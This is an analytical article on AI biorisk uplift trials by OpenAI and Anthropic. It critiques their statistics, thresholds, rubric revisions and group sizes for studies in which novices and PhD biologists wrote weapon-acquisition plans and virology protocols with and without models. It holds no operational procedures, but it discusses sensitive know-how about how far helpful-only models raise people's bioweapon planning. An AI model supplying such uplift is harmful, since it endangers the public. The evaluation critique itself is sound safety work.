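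Their own example of a smallest effect worth detecting is an uplift ratio of 5×, which would be a poor choice for a trial like this one. On a scale that ends at 10, the model group can reach five times the control mean only if the control mean is 2 or lower. A trial designed around that figure could fail to detect an improvement from mediocre answers to nearly perfect ones.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out its protocol with volunteers, concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". It favored detailed accounts of how participants use a model and react to errors. Unlike a mean score, such accounts can show why a model helps and may suggest particular safeguards. But a company deciding whether to restrict a model, as OpenAI was, still needs some way to tell a real improvement from one due to chance.

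### Scoring, generality and who pays

Walsh was less concerned with the correction than with how much weight both sides gave to statistical significance. Significance depends on the size of the trial as well as the model's effect, and Walsh pointed out that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants.

The scoring rule he criticized, under which one missed early step could cancel credit for later ones, also makes real effects harder to detect. When one mistake can lose someone several points, people who know about the same amount get more widely scattered scores. If the rule raised the standard deviation on a task from 2 points to 2.5, the smallest gain the trial could detect with 80% power at the usual significance threshold would rise from 1.4 points to about 1.8.

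Differences between participants also add scatter to the scores. During its exercise, RAND added a team with long experience of language models, and that team's average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. According to Walsh, RAND concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than its access to a model. If participants differ that much in ability, small groups can easily differ by chance. Recording each person's ability before the trial and adjusting for it would help, which is the best argument for the analysis of covariance that Marcus's colleague proposed.

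Walsh also doubted that the results would generalise. He was wrong that OpenAI had used only one threat scenario, but a narrower version of his concern is reasonable. Each stage had only one task, so the results can't be used to tell whether GPT-4 helped more with one stage than another or had more information about one agent. The trial also tested only one generation of one model, though OpenAI did identify it as equivalent to gpt-4-0613 in its developer service, whereas RAND did not name the models it used.

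Finally, Walsh argued that if AI companies fund studies of their own products, a perceived conflict of interest will linger whenever the results inform governance or public opinion. OpenAI chose the correction, which made its product look safer. That is not evidence of bad faith, especially as OpenAI disclosed in the footnote how the choice had affected the result. But readers cannot check whether OpenAI would have applied an equally strict correction if the results had pointed the other way.

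Outside funding would not fully solve this, because independent researchers may not get access to unreleased or modified models such as the helpful-only GPT-4. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that companies deposit their analysis plans before a trial in a secure register kept by government AI safety institutes, where independent reviewers can examine them without making sensitive details public. If OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main measure in such a plan, there would have been little dispute over its statistics.

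### What the scores support

OpenAI and Marcus disagreed less on the central question than their argument suggests. Although the results were not statistically significant, OpenAI interpreted them to mean that the helpful-only GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". The experts' gain was probably real, given the footnote and the consistent direction of the results, but the evidence is moderate and comes from one small trial. The trial supports no firm conclusion about students.

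OpenAI's better-known phrase, "at most a mild uplift", is harder to defend, because a non-significant result can't establish an upper limit. The footnote allows a rough estimate of that limit. If it refers to the experts alone and to a one-sided test, the lower end of the 90% confidence interval must be above zero. The interval is symmetrical around 0.88, so its upper end must be below 1.76 points, about a fifth of the scale's range. Whether a gain of that size is mild depends on how much extra accuracy would be dangerous, which OpenAI said it did not know, and Marcus had no better basis for calling 0.88 points "a lot".

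OpenAI publicly released the raw results needed to improve on these estimates. Of the nine evaluations of harmful uses that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, this was the only one with available data. A reanalysis could average each participant's accuracy over the five tasks, compare the groups separately for experts and students, and report the differences with confidence intervals. No independent group appears to have published such a reanalysis. Vaccaro and colleagues list the trial with a single uplift ratio of 1.15× and the label "not significant", which is the result after the kind of correction they warn against.

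OpenAI's next published trial, reported in *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), did not resolve the dispute. The company again compared experts and novices with and without a model, but it presented the pass rates in a chart, and the accompanying text gives no group sizes or significance test.

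## Anthropic's weapon-planning trials with novices, 2024–2025

Between March 2024 and May 2025, Anthropic reported trials in which novices answered test questions or, in later trials, spent up to two days writing plans. Unlike OpenAI's study, the later trials had numerical thresholds, so Anthropic could compare each model's uplift ratio with a figure it had already published or chosen. But where Anthropic gave the size of its groups, they were even smaller than OpenAI's, and one threshold was too high for any result to reach.

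### Claude 3 and the question test

Claude 3 came out in March 2024, about five weeks after OpenAI's study. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* describes a trial in which participants answered harmful questions about biology. The control group used Google, a second group used Claude 3 with its safeguards, and a third used a version without safeguards. People with the unrestricted version were somewhat more accurate than the control group and took less time, which Anthropic called a "minor uplift". People with the safeguarded version did no better than the control group on either measure.

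Testing both versions was a good choice, because OpenAI's design had not let it measure the effect of refusals separately. If Anthropic's groups were otherwise alike, the safeguards removed all the benefit that the trial could measure.

Anthropic also set a threshold for concern, which Claude 3 did not reach. The threshold was met if people below expert level were more than 25% more accurate with the model than with Google alone. Anthropic deliberately set it low because experts had persuaded the company that a strict pass mark was hard to define. If a model had reached the threshold, Anthropic would have consulted specialists and read the transcripts closely to decide whether the danger was real or the threshold too cautious.

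The trigger of a 25% increase is ambiguous. If the control group answered 40% of the questions correctly, the trigger could be 50% (a quarter more) or 65% (25 percentage points more). Anthropic did not say which it meant, and it published no accuracy figures or group sizes. Readers therefore cannot tell how far below the trigger the result fell, or whether the safeguarded version made no difference or the groups were too small to show one. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that it was becoming more confident in such trials as a measure of the risk a model adds.

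### From questions to whole plans

Anthropic updated the Claude 3 document in June and October 2024 for two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both updates mention tests of whether the model improved non-experts' performance, but neither gives a score. Anthropic published scores in February 2025, but for a different task, in which participants had to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

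Anthropic made the change because of the kind of attacker it had in mind. Its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* defines the concern as significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, through a long, failure-prone process that often has one or more bottlenecks. A set of separate questions can't show whether someone would get through such a process. Participants can see from the questions what they need to know, whereas a planner has to work that out, choose between approaches, and make each step fit the ones before it.

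A model has more opportunities to help or mislead a novice who is writing a long plan. Long plans are also harder to grade because no two are alike. OpenAI had avoided this problem by setting short, separate tasks.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In the February 2025 trials, participants had 12 hours across two days to write their plans. The control group had basic internet resources, and the model group also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its safeguards removed. Both groups could use any software but received no advice on how to use it. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

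Anthropic ran the exercise with its own employees and with contractors from Sepal AI, a company that supplies people to train and test AI models. The contractors averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while employees averaged 27% and 57%. Both groups' averages were about 2.1 times as high with the model, and one employee scored 91%.

Even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in reality, so a score of 91% does not mean a 91% chance of success.

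Scores varied more in the groups that used Claude. Anthropic reported ± 21 and ± 20 points for these groups, compared with ± 9 for both control groups. Access to Claude seems to have helped some people much more than others, which the average scores don't show. A company worried about the rare capable attacker would want to know what the top few participants did differently. However, part of the spread may be due to participants using different versions of the model.

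Before the trial, Anthropic preregistered an average of 80% in the model group as a sign that the model had reached the ASL-3 capability threshold. It treated scores below 50% as a sign that several key steps were wrong. Averages of 50% and 57% fell between these marks. The company then turned to a separate pair of thresholds for the uplift ratio, under which 2.1× was low enough to be acceptable. It kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the lower level of protection but warned that its next model might well need more.

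### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

The next trial, in May 2025, kept the same basic task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives a group size for the first time, 8 to 10 people, with up to two days for the plan. The participants were contractors from Sepal AI and Mercor, another supplier of workers for AI projects. Deloitte again marked the plans. The model groups had versions of Claude without safeguards and could turn on a research tool and extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's participants had used a GPT-4 that could not browse the web, so Anthropic's trial was a fairer test of the product at its best.

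| Trial | Model | Control mean | Model group's mean | Uplift ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, Sepal AI contractors | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 2.1× | 4.2× |
| February 2025, Anthropic employees | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 2.1× | 3.7× |
| May 2025, Sepal AI and Mercor contractors | Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× | 4× |
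| May 2025, Sepal AI and Mercor contractors | Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× | 4× |

The last column assumes that scores cannot exceed 100%. The May ratios differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded means (63 ÷ 25 is 2.52), presumably because Anthropic divided unrounded figures.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 threshold, but that Opus 4 came too close for the company to rule out that it did. This was one reason Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 as a precaution.

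Every participant's plan had at least one critical failure, including the plans written with Opus 4, so neither the model group nor the control group produced a workable plan. But even if nine people try and all nine fail, the true chance of success could be as high as about 28% (at 95% confidence), because nine failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time at that rate. In a later essay, Anthropic wrote that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. This difference matters because a plan with one fatal mistake is closer to working than a plan with several, particularly if its author has time to find and correct the mistake.

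The same essay presents the result as an update to RAND's 2023 exercise, which found no statistically significant difference between plans written with language models and plans written with the internet alone. Better models are the most likely reason for the change, but RAND also used teams and a different scoring method, and no one has given Anthropic's task to people using a 2023 model.

### The thresholds of 2.8× and 5×

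Anthropic used two thresholds for the uplift ratio. It considered the added risk acceptable at 2.8× or below and expected significant additional risk at 5× or above. A result between the two would be inconclusive. Both figures came from an internal threat analysis that the company has not published.

Anthropic originally worked out these figures for a "real-world" trial, where the outcome might be a person's chance of success. That chance could plausibly rise fivefold, for example from 1% to 5%. A written score has a maximum, so with a control mean of 25%, the highest possible ratio is 100 ÷ 25 = 4×. The trial would have fallen short of 5× even if everyone in the Opus 4 group had submitted a perfect plan.

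In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that the threshold would require a score of 125%. They said this might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores. They also doubted that secrecy could justify the omission, since the top mark on a scale is not dangerous information.

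A 5× uplift is possible only if the control mean is 20% or lower. The mean was higher than that in all three control groups that Anthropic reported. Two of those groups were from February, so the company could have noticed the problem before it ran the May trial. The 2.8× threshold can be reached, since with a control mean of 25% it corresponds to an average of 70% in the model group. Opus 4's group fell 7 points short of that.

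In May, Anthropic added an alternative to the 5× limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, without defining it. There are at least three ways to read this:

- The difference between the two means. The model group would need 25% + 80% = 105%, which is also impossible.
- The difference divided by the model group's mean, a formula that Ho and Berg suggested. It equals 0.8 exactly when the ratio is 5×, so it would be the same unreachable threshold in another form.
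- The model group's mean score. This would match the average of 80% that Anthropic had preregistered in February, and it would correspond to a ratio of 3.2×.

Only the last of these can be reached, and it is probably what Anthropic meant, although "raw uplift" is an odd name for a score that is not compared with the control group's. On that reading, Opus 4 scored 17 points below the level of significant additional risk.

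Anthropic described its use of these limits in a written trial as conservative. A written trial leaves out practical skill, access to materials and persistence, so a model that helps with a plan may help much less with carrying it out. This argument is reasonable, but a written trial can also understate a model's effect, because a rubric gives partial credit whereas a real project succeeds only if every essential step does.

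A modest ratio between rubric scores can go with a large ratio between chances of success. Suppose a plan has ten essential steps, and a novice gets each one right 50% of the time without a model and 70% of the time with one. The average score rises by a factor of 1.4, but the chance of getting all ten steps right rises from about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰) to about 2.8% (0.7¹⁰), a factor of nearly 29. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, so these numbers are only an illustration. Whether the written thresholds were conservative depends on which of the two effects is larger, and Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the real world.

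### How uncertain the ratios are

Anthropic published each mean with a ± figure but did not explain what the figure was. It could be the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores varied, or half the width of a 95% confidence interval, which describes how precisely the trial measured the mean. A later revision of the Claude 4 system card has the same numbers and still does not explain the ± figures.

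The choice makes a real difference, as the Opus 4 result shows. Take nine people per group, the middle of the stated range. If ± 13 is a standard deviation, the standard error of each mean is 13 ÷ √9, or about 4.3 points. That is 6.9% of the Opus 4 mean and 17.3% of the control mean. For a ratio, these relative errors combine as √(0.069² + 0.173²), which is about 0.19. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 1.7× to 3.6×. If ± 13 is half of a confidence interval, the standard error is 13 ÷ 1.96, or 6.6 points, and the interval for the ratio widens to about 1.4× to 4.4×. (The upper end can exceed 4× because the true control mean may be lower than 25%.)

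| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval if ± is a standard deviation | 95% interval if ± is half a confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, ratio to control | 2.5× | 1.7× to 3.6× | 1.4× to 4.4× |
| Sonnet 4, ratio to control | 1.7× | 1.1× to 2.5× | 0.9× to 3.0× |
| Opus 4 minus control | 38 points | 26 to 50 | 20 to 56 |
| Opus 4 minus Sonnet 4 | 21 points | 10 to 32 | 4 to 38 |

A standard error is a less likely meaning, because it would imply that scores in the control group had a standard deviation of 39 points. With a mean of 25%, that is hardly possible unless nearly everyone scored close to 0 or 100.

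On either plausible reading, the intervals for the differences are entirely above zero. If the groups were comparable, access to Opus 4 almost certainly improved the plans, and this is much stronger evidence of an effect than OpenAI had for GPT-4. The effect was large enough to detect with fewer than a dozen people per group.

The trial was much worse at determining whether the ratio was above or below 2.8×, as the thresholds required. Both intervals for Opus 4 include 2.8×. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because an error of a few percentage points is large relative to its mean of 25%. If that mean had been 22.5%, with all else equal, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been 2.8×. Anthropic was therefore right not to treat 2.53× as a pass, although it said only that the result was close and gave no interval.

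The conclusion about Sonnet 4 depends on what the ± figures mean. The trial rules out a ratio of 2.8× for that model if they are standard deviations, but not if they are half-widths of confidence intervals.

A much larger trial could have settled the matter. If the means stayed the same and ± 13 is a standard deviation, Anthropic would have needed about 110 people per group to bring the top of the Opus 4 interval below 2.8×. It would have had to pay more than 200 people for two days each and show half of them what an unrestricted model can do. Stating thresholds as differences in points would have helped at no extra cost, because a difference doesn't have this kind of ceiling problem and is less sensitive to a small error in a low control mean.

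### How a new rubric changed an old result

In February, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was about 2.1×. In May, Anthropic gave it as 1.53× because Deloitte had updated the rubric. The model had not changed, and the May figure appears to come from the earlier round of testing. The new rubric cut the apparent gain over the control group by more than half, from about 110% to 53%.

Anthropic did not describe the revision or publish the new means, so the cause of the lower ratio is uncertain. The May control group averaged 25%, close to the earlier ones. If the two sets of control participants were similar, the new rubric must have taken marks mainly from plans written with Claude. Perhaps it improved on the old rubric by giving less credit for detail that looked impressive but would not have worked. A more generous rubric could also have lowered the ratio without changing the gap between the groups.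 For example, adding 25 points to the contractors' February scores of 24% and 50% would give 49% and 75%, a ratio of 1.53×. This is probably not what happened, because it would have raised the control group's average too.

Anthropic revised the rubric but left the limits at 2.8× and 5×. If the revision lowered Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5× under the old rubric, well above the 2.8× limit for acceptable risk. The effect may not have been proportional, and only Deloitte and Anthropic could check. But a threshold for the ratio means little if the rubric changes, and Anthropic did not explain why 2.8× was the right limit under both rubrics.

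Comparisons between models are more reliable when they use the same version of the rubric. On the updated version, the ratios were 1.53× for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. However, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet result came from an earlier round with different participants, so the small difference between 1.53× and 1.70× could easily be due to chance.

### Employees and contractors

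Using Anthropic employees in the February trials would tend to increase the measured uplift, for three reasons. Employees probably know better than most people how to get good answers from Claude. They may also have opinions about what the trial ought to find. Finally, those in the control group had to give up a tool that many of them presumably use every day, so they could have performed worse than people used to working with a search engine.

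The contractors' results suggest that including employees had little effect on the measured uplift. Employees scored a few points higher than contractors both with and without the model, but the ratio between the two scores was the same for both groups. Anthropic still dropped employees from the May trial.

Sepal AI and Mercor recruit people for AI work, so their contractors have probably had more practice with language models than the general public. This may be appropriate, since a determined attacker would practice too. A bigger problem is that Anthropic called the participants novices without reporting their education or laboratory experience. OpenAI's "students" turned out to be better trained than it had intended, which readers know only because OpenAI published their ages and backgrounds. In Anthropic's trials, a control mean of about 25% suggests that the participants found the task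 hard, but it can't show how much of a science degree, if any, they had completed.

### Which version of the model people used

Companies often test a model while they are still training it, so the version in a trial may differ from the one they release. Anthropic did not repeat the February trials with the final Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Instead, it checked that the final model's scores on automated tests were within the range of the earlier version's. This was a sensible way to save effort, but it assumes that two models with similar test scores are equally helpful to people, and companies run uplift trials because that assumption may be wrong.

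The participants in February also used different model versions, according to a caption in Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025). Sepal AI's contractors used two preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic described only one of them as helpful-only. Employees used either a different preview version or the publicly released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some participants may therefore have met refusals, which would have lowered the measured uplift, even though the system card described a model with its safeguards removed.

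Some employees used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic found that it and the newer model performed comparably, and that groups with either one "seemed to outperform" those with only the internet. Customers had been using that version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet since October 2024, when Anthropic released it without publishing any trial figures. Much of the uplift Anthropic reported in February 2025 was therefore probably not new.

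Anthropic tested an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4 that it thought was probably less capable than the final model, so the ratio of 1.70× is probably too low. To reach 2.8×, the group using the final model would have needed to average 70%, 28 points more than the group using the earlier version. So large an improvement late in training seems unlikely. Anthropic called these results initial and planned more analysis and testing, but did not expect the further work to change its conclusion. The revised system card still has the original figures.

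### Random assignment, blinding and supervision

Anthropic called its trials "controlled", meaning they had a comparison group, but it did not say whether it had assigned people to the groups at random. If most of one supplier's contractors ended up in the same group, for example, the difference in scores could partly reflect who was in each group. The 38-point difference in the Opus 4 trial is probably too large to be explained entirely this way. But such an imbalance could easily account for a few points, which would have been enough to decide whether the ratio fell above or below 2.8×.

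It is also unclear whether Deloitte's graders knew which plans came from the model group. Even if nobody told them, they may have recognized the style of a language model. Knowing could bias them either way, since they might be impressed by polished writing or check it more carefully for errors. Anthropic did not report how many people graded each plan or how closely they agreed. This matters because, in the same system card, Anthropic called another of its biology tests unreliable due to human grading. Claude's score on that 33-question test had moved between 17 and 18 from one model to the next with no clear trend.

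Deloitte's staff marked the plans, wrote the 33 questions, helped to develop a set of automated laboratory-planning tasks, and spent three days red-teaming each model. If Deloitte misjudged which steps are hardest for an attacker, the same mistake could affect all four kinds of evidence. Gryphon's work for several developers had raised the same problem a year earlier.

Anthropic did not say whether it watched the participants over the two days, or whether the control group's "basic internet resources" included the AI-written summaries that search engines now provide. In a control group of nine, one member who secretly used a chatbot and scored 63% instead of 25% would have raised the group's mean from 25% to about 29% and lowered Opus 4's ratio from 2.5× to about 2.2×.

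### No later planning trial with novices

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists Anthropic's Claude 4 trial and none from the other six. The Claude 4 trial appears to be the last planning trial with novices that Anthropic has published. The company later co-sponsored a study of novices in a laboratory and recruited people with doctorates for its subsequent written trials.

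The likely reason is how Anthropic uses its thresholds. According to the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a 2026 model, the company tested whether that model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. A trial with novices can't test this. Once a company has applied the stronger safeguards to a model, another novice trial is unlikely to change what the company does next. Without newer published results, nobody outside Anthropic can say how much further the novice scores have risen since May 2025, or whether a novice with a current model can now write a plan without a critical failure.

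## Anthropic's trials with trained biologists, 2025–2026

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help novices. Under Anthropic's policy, a later model would need stronger protections if it crossed the next threshold, then called CBRN-4, by substantially helping a moderately resourced state weapons program. Anthropic compared this to raising a second-tier state program to the level of a first-tier one.

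Anthropic used people with doctorates in biology because a company cannot recruit a state weapons program for an experiment. The choice reflects an earlier version of its policy, which Anthropic quoted in April 2026. That version described a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists coming close, with a model's help, to a world-class state team. The participants represent the entry-level team, though how well they do so is uncertain. Anthropic acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of such attackers, partly because it could not access some of the relevant information.

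Anthropic called these participants "PhD-level experts" in November 2025, but in June 2026 it described teams led by similar people as "non-expert". Both labels make sense, because someone with a doctorate in molecular biology is an expert compared with an undergraduate but a beginner compared with someone who has spent a career in biodefense.

### Claude Opus 4.5: a near miss

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a trial in which people with doctorates wrote a step-by-step protocol for a difficult virology task. Deloitte, which had marked the novices' plans, designed the trial and the rubric. The model group used an early helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5, while the control group had only the internet. Both groups had four days. Anthropic later reported that the model group had 10 people and the control group had 11.

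The company preregistered two results that would each be an important signal of growing capability: an uplift ratio above 2×, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, in the model group. The uplift ratio was 1.97×, and the model group averaged 5.8 critical failures and a score of 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The control group's mean must therefore have been about 0.34 (0.668 ÷ 1.97). A ratio of 2× would have required a model-group mean of about 0.678, so the trial missed the first threshold by roughly 0.01. That is about one point per person if the rubric had 96 points, as it did in a later round. A trial with 21 people cannot distinguish 1.97× from 2×, so the result neither supports nor rules out an uplift above the threshold.

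Anthropic called its thresholds highly conservative because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unusable, and because a written protocol may not predict laboratory performance well. It concluded that Opus 4.5 had not reached CBRN-4, but said this was less clear than it would have liked.

The same system card gives results for two older models on this task, 1.82× for Opus 4 and 1.32× for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants in the Opus 4 trial had only two days, and their control group's mean score works out to about 0.27. Dividing Opus 4.5's score by that mean would have given 2.4×, well above the threshold. Anthropic was right to use the control group that also had four days, because extra time helps people without a model too.

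### Claude Opus 4.6: better on benchmarks, worse in the trial

In February 2026, Anthropic reported two expert trials with its next model, Claude Opus 4.6. The first, a new trial, tested whether the model could act as an "expert creative biologist" and raise trained researchers to the level of the world's best. According to Anthropic, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on novel biological workflows. Some had the model and the rest had only the internet. Several specialists, including former government staff, graded each report independently.

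The company had preregistered two conditions for concern: a significant difference between the groups, and at least some participants who fully succeeded. The model group scored about twice as high as the control group and wrote more of the high-scoring reports, but graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. People using Opus 4.6 did not do statistically significantly better than people using Opus 4.5. Requiring full success is sensible for a test of novel work, where a half-right report may be useless, but it also means that doubling the average score was not enough to count as a warning.

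The second trial repeated the virology protocol task and gave participants three days. People using Opus 4.6 averaged a score of 0.52 and 6.6 critical failures, both worse than the Opus 4.5 group. But Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on the company's automated biology tests. It scored 0.603 against 0.524 on creative biology questions, and passed the lower threshold on all six computational tasks, compared with three for Opus 4.5.

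The shorter time may explain the drop, or the two groups of ten may have differed by chance. Opus 4.6 may also have had more knowledge without being more useful to a person writing a protocol. The trial can't separate these explanations, but the result is a reason for caution about using benchmark scores to predict uplift. Anthropic used them this way increasingly often later in the year.

Between the rounds, Anthropic changed its reported results for Opus 4.5 from a score of 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures, given in November, to 0.61 and 5.6. It gave no reason alongside the new figures. Rounding can't account for the difference, and the score got worse while the failure count improved. Graders may have marked the protocols again. If the control mean stayed at 0.34, the revised uplift ratio would be 1.8× instead of 1.97×, but the control group's marks may have changed too.

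Anthropic also tightened its threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8 after consulting experts, saying the new figure better reflected the obstacles people face when they take a complex protocol into a laboratory. A simple calculation supports this. If a participant had the same, independent chance of failing at each of the 18 points, an average of 4.5 failures would mean a 25% chance at each point, and only about 0.6% of protocols would have no critical failure (0.75¹⁸). An average of 1.8 would mean a 10% chance at each point, and about 15% of protocols would have none (0.9¹⁸). The old threshold could therefore have been met when almost nobody had a workable protocol.

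The new threshold has the opposite weakness, which is that it gives a late warning. When a group averages 1.8 failures, perhaps one trained biologist in seven can already write a protocol without a fatal error. In practice, failures also cluster in weaker protocols, so a few participants could succeed while the average was still well above 1.8. A threshold based on the group's best protocols would address this directly.

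### Claude Mythos Preview: two trials and a confusion of scores

Anthropic finished Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. It was the first model the company assessed under its new policy with the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. Anthropic again ran two trials, both with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons or biodefense.

The virology protocol trial had four groups. According to Anthropic, 6 people had only the internet, 10 had Opus 4.6, and 12 had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. The fourth group consisted of five attempts by Mythos Preview working as an agent, planning and using software tools over many steps without a person directing each one. Participants had 16 working hours over three days.

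The rubric had 96 points and the same 18 possible critical failures. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. The best had two, as did the best written with Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and all but two protocols had at least four critical failures. Anthropic reported that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the control group and better on average than the Opus 4.6 group.

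The average of 4.3 was far from the new threshold of 1.8, but it would have met the old one of 4.5, which Anthropic had preregistered only five months earlier as an important signal of growing capability. Anthropic had tightened the threshold before it reported this result and had given a reasonable justification. Still, someone who read only the April result would not know that the model had met the original threshold.

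| Group | Period allowed | People or runs | Mean score | Mean critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not stated | Not stated | 0.403 | 9.6 |
| Opus 4 | 2 days | Not stated | 0.498 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 10 people | 0.668, later 0.61 | 5.8, later 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 10 people | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 3 days | 12 people | About 0.64, from a chart | 4.3 |
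| Mythos Preview as an agent | Not stated | 5 runs | About 0.68, from a chart | 4.0 |

Anthropic's text on the virology protocol trial reports only critical failures, with 4.3 for people using Mythos Preview and 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. The mean scores appear in a chart, from which readers have taken different pairs of numbers. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, gives a range from 0.27 for a control group to 0.68 for the agent. Another published reading gives 0.37 for a control group and 0.64 for Mythos Preview.

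The two control scores, 0.27 and 0.37, most likely come from two control groups. Anthropic showed the earlier Opus 4.5 trial, which had its own control group of 11, alongside the 2026 results, but does not make clear which group got which score. A mean of 0.64 is 2.4 times the lower score but only 1.7 times the higher one, so whether it meets the original 2× threshold depends on which control score is used. The four groups included 28 people. Some readers count 33 participants, but that total includes five runs by the agent.

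The other trial was about novel threats. Ten people had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological scenario, using Mythos Preview with web search and extended thinking. Several outside experts graded the plans independently. The result would count as notable only if the model had substantially improved at least one plan that could credibly be carried out, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models.

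No plan met that standard. Even the best had technical gaps that specialists could find, and graders sometimes saw the model elaborate on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Anthropic described no control group, so the exercise was closer to graded red-teaming than to an uplift trial, and graders had to estimate how much of a plan's quality came from the model.

Anthropic contrasted these results with a separate red-teaming exercise, in which specialists using the same model consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. It concluded that the model multiplies the abilities people already have. That is plausible, but the specialists judged the feasibility of their own scenarios, while outsiders graded the biologists' plans, so some of the gap could come from the specialists' more lenient marking.

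In the two earlier rounds, Anthropic had listed the protocol trial as a test for the higher threshold. In April it moved the trial to the tests for the lower level of capability, which concerns known weapons, because the task relied on published methods. Anthropic already treated its models as having that capability, so its most carefully scored expert trial now had little bearing on any open decision.

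### When the comparison group has an earlier model

Giving the comparison group last year's model, rather than internet access alone, shows how much the new model adds to what people can already use. This helps a company decide whether a release would make the world more dangerous, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally helpful one is already on sale.

The weakness is that small gains can add up without any of them looking alarming. If five successive models each raise scores by 20%, the last scores about 2.5 times as high as the starting point (1.2⁵). Anthropic worried about this "frog-boiling effect" in one of its automated tests, where gradual changes could hide that a model had crossed an important threshold. Its stated baseline for uplift, the tools available in 2023, guards against such drift. But the April scenario trial required results to stand out from those of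 earlier models, so a plan that would have been alarming in 2023 might not have counted if the previous model could also have produced it.

Comparing two models also takes more participants than comparing a model with a search engine, because the difference is usually smaller. Suppose the number of critical failures per participant had a standard deviation of 2.5. Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.6 was 2.3 failures, and its 95% confidence interval would be about 0.1 to 4.5. Its advantage over Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, was 1.3 failures, with an interval of about −0.9 to 3.5. The trials would therefore not establish that Mythos Preview helped biologists more than Opus 4.5 did.

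Anthropic probably also reused the February results for the Opus 4.6 group, since the average of 6.6 failures and the three-day period match exactly. Doing so would have saved money and exposed fewer people to sensitive material. It would also mean that Anthropic did not randomly assign participants to Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, so any difference between the two rounds of recruits would look like a difference between the models.

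This problem affects every comparison across rounds. Between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, the time allowed went from two days to four and then to three, and Anthropic revised at least one set of scores. The company gave a figure of 16 working hours for both the Opus 4.5 and the later groups, so the difference between three and four days matters less, although an extra day still gives people more time to think. Dividing each round's scores by its control group's mean removes some of these effects, but the resulting ratios are sensitive to errors in a low control mean, as in the novice trials.

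The broad trend is still believable. Critical failures fell from 9.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, a large drop over about 14 months of releases. The order of neighboring models is much less certain. Anthropic could make later rounds easier to compare by giving a small group the same old model each time and having graders re-mark a few old protocols without knowing their age.

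### When the model works as an agent

In the five agent runs, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the people who used it. Anthropic placed the runs between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the human results, so each run did better than 6 to 10 of the 12 people in the group.

These runs show that trained biologists added little on average to what the model could do alone, though they don't measure uplift because no person took part. Some biologists may even have made the model's work worse, perhaps by steering it toward a poor approach or leaving out good material. If so, a trial with a chatbot partly measures how well participants use chatbots, and a company that relied on it would underestimate what a practiced user could get from the model.

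Agents also make the distinction between novices and experts less important when the task is to write a protocol. A biologist in a chat has to ask the right questions, but someone who gives an agent a goal may need much less knowledge to get the same document. Training would still matter for judging whether the protocol was right and for carrying it out. Each of the five runs contained three to five critical failures, which an untrained reader would be unlikely to spot.

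A human participant produced the best protocol, with only two failures, fewer than any of the agent's runs. The agent's five runs show how much its output varies, but they don't capture the variation among people. Testing the agent is cheap, so developers could run it hundreds of times to look for exceptional results. They would still need human participants to find out what a skilled user can add.

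### Claude Mythos 5: teams in place of individuals

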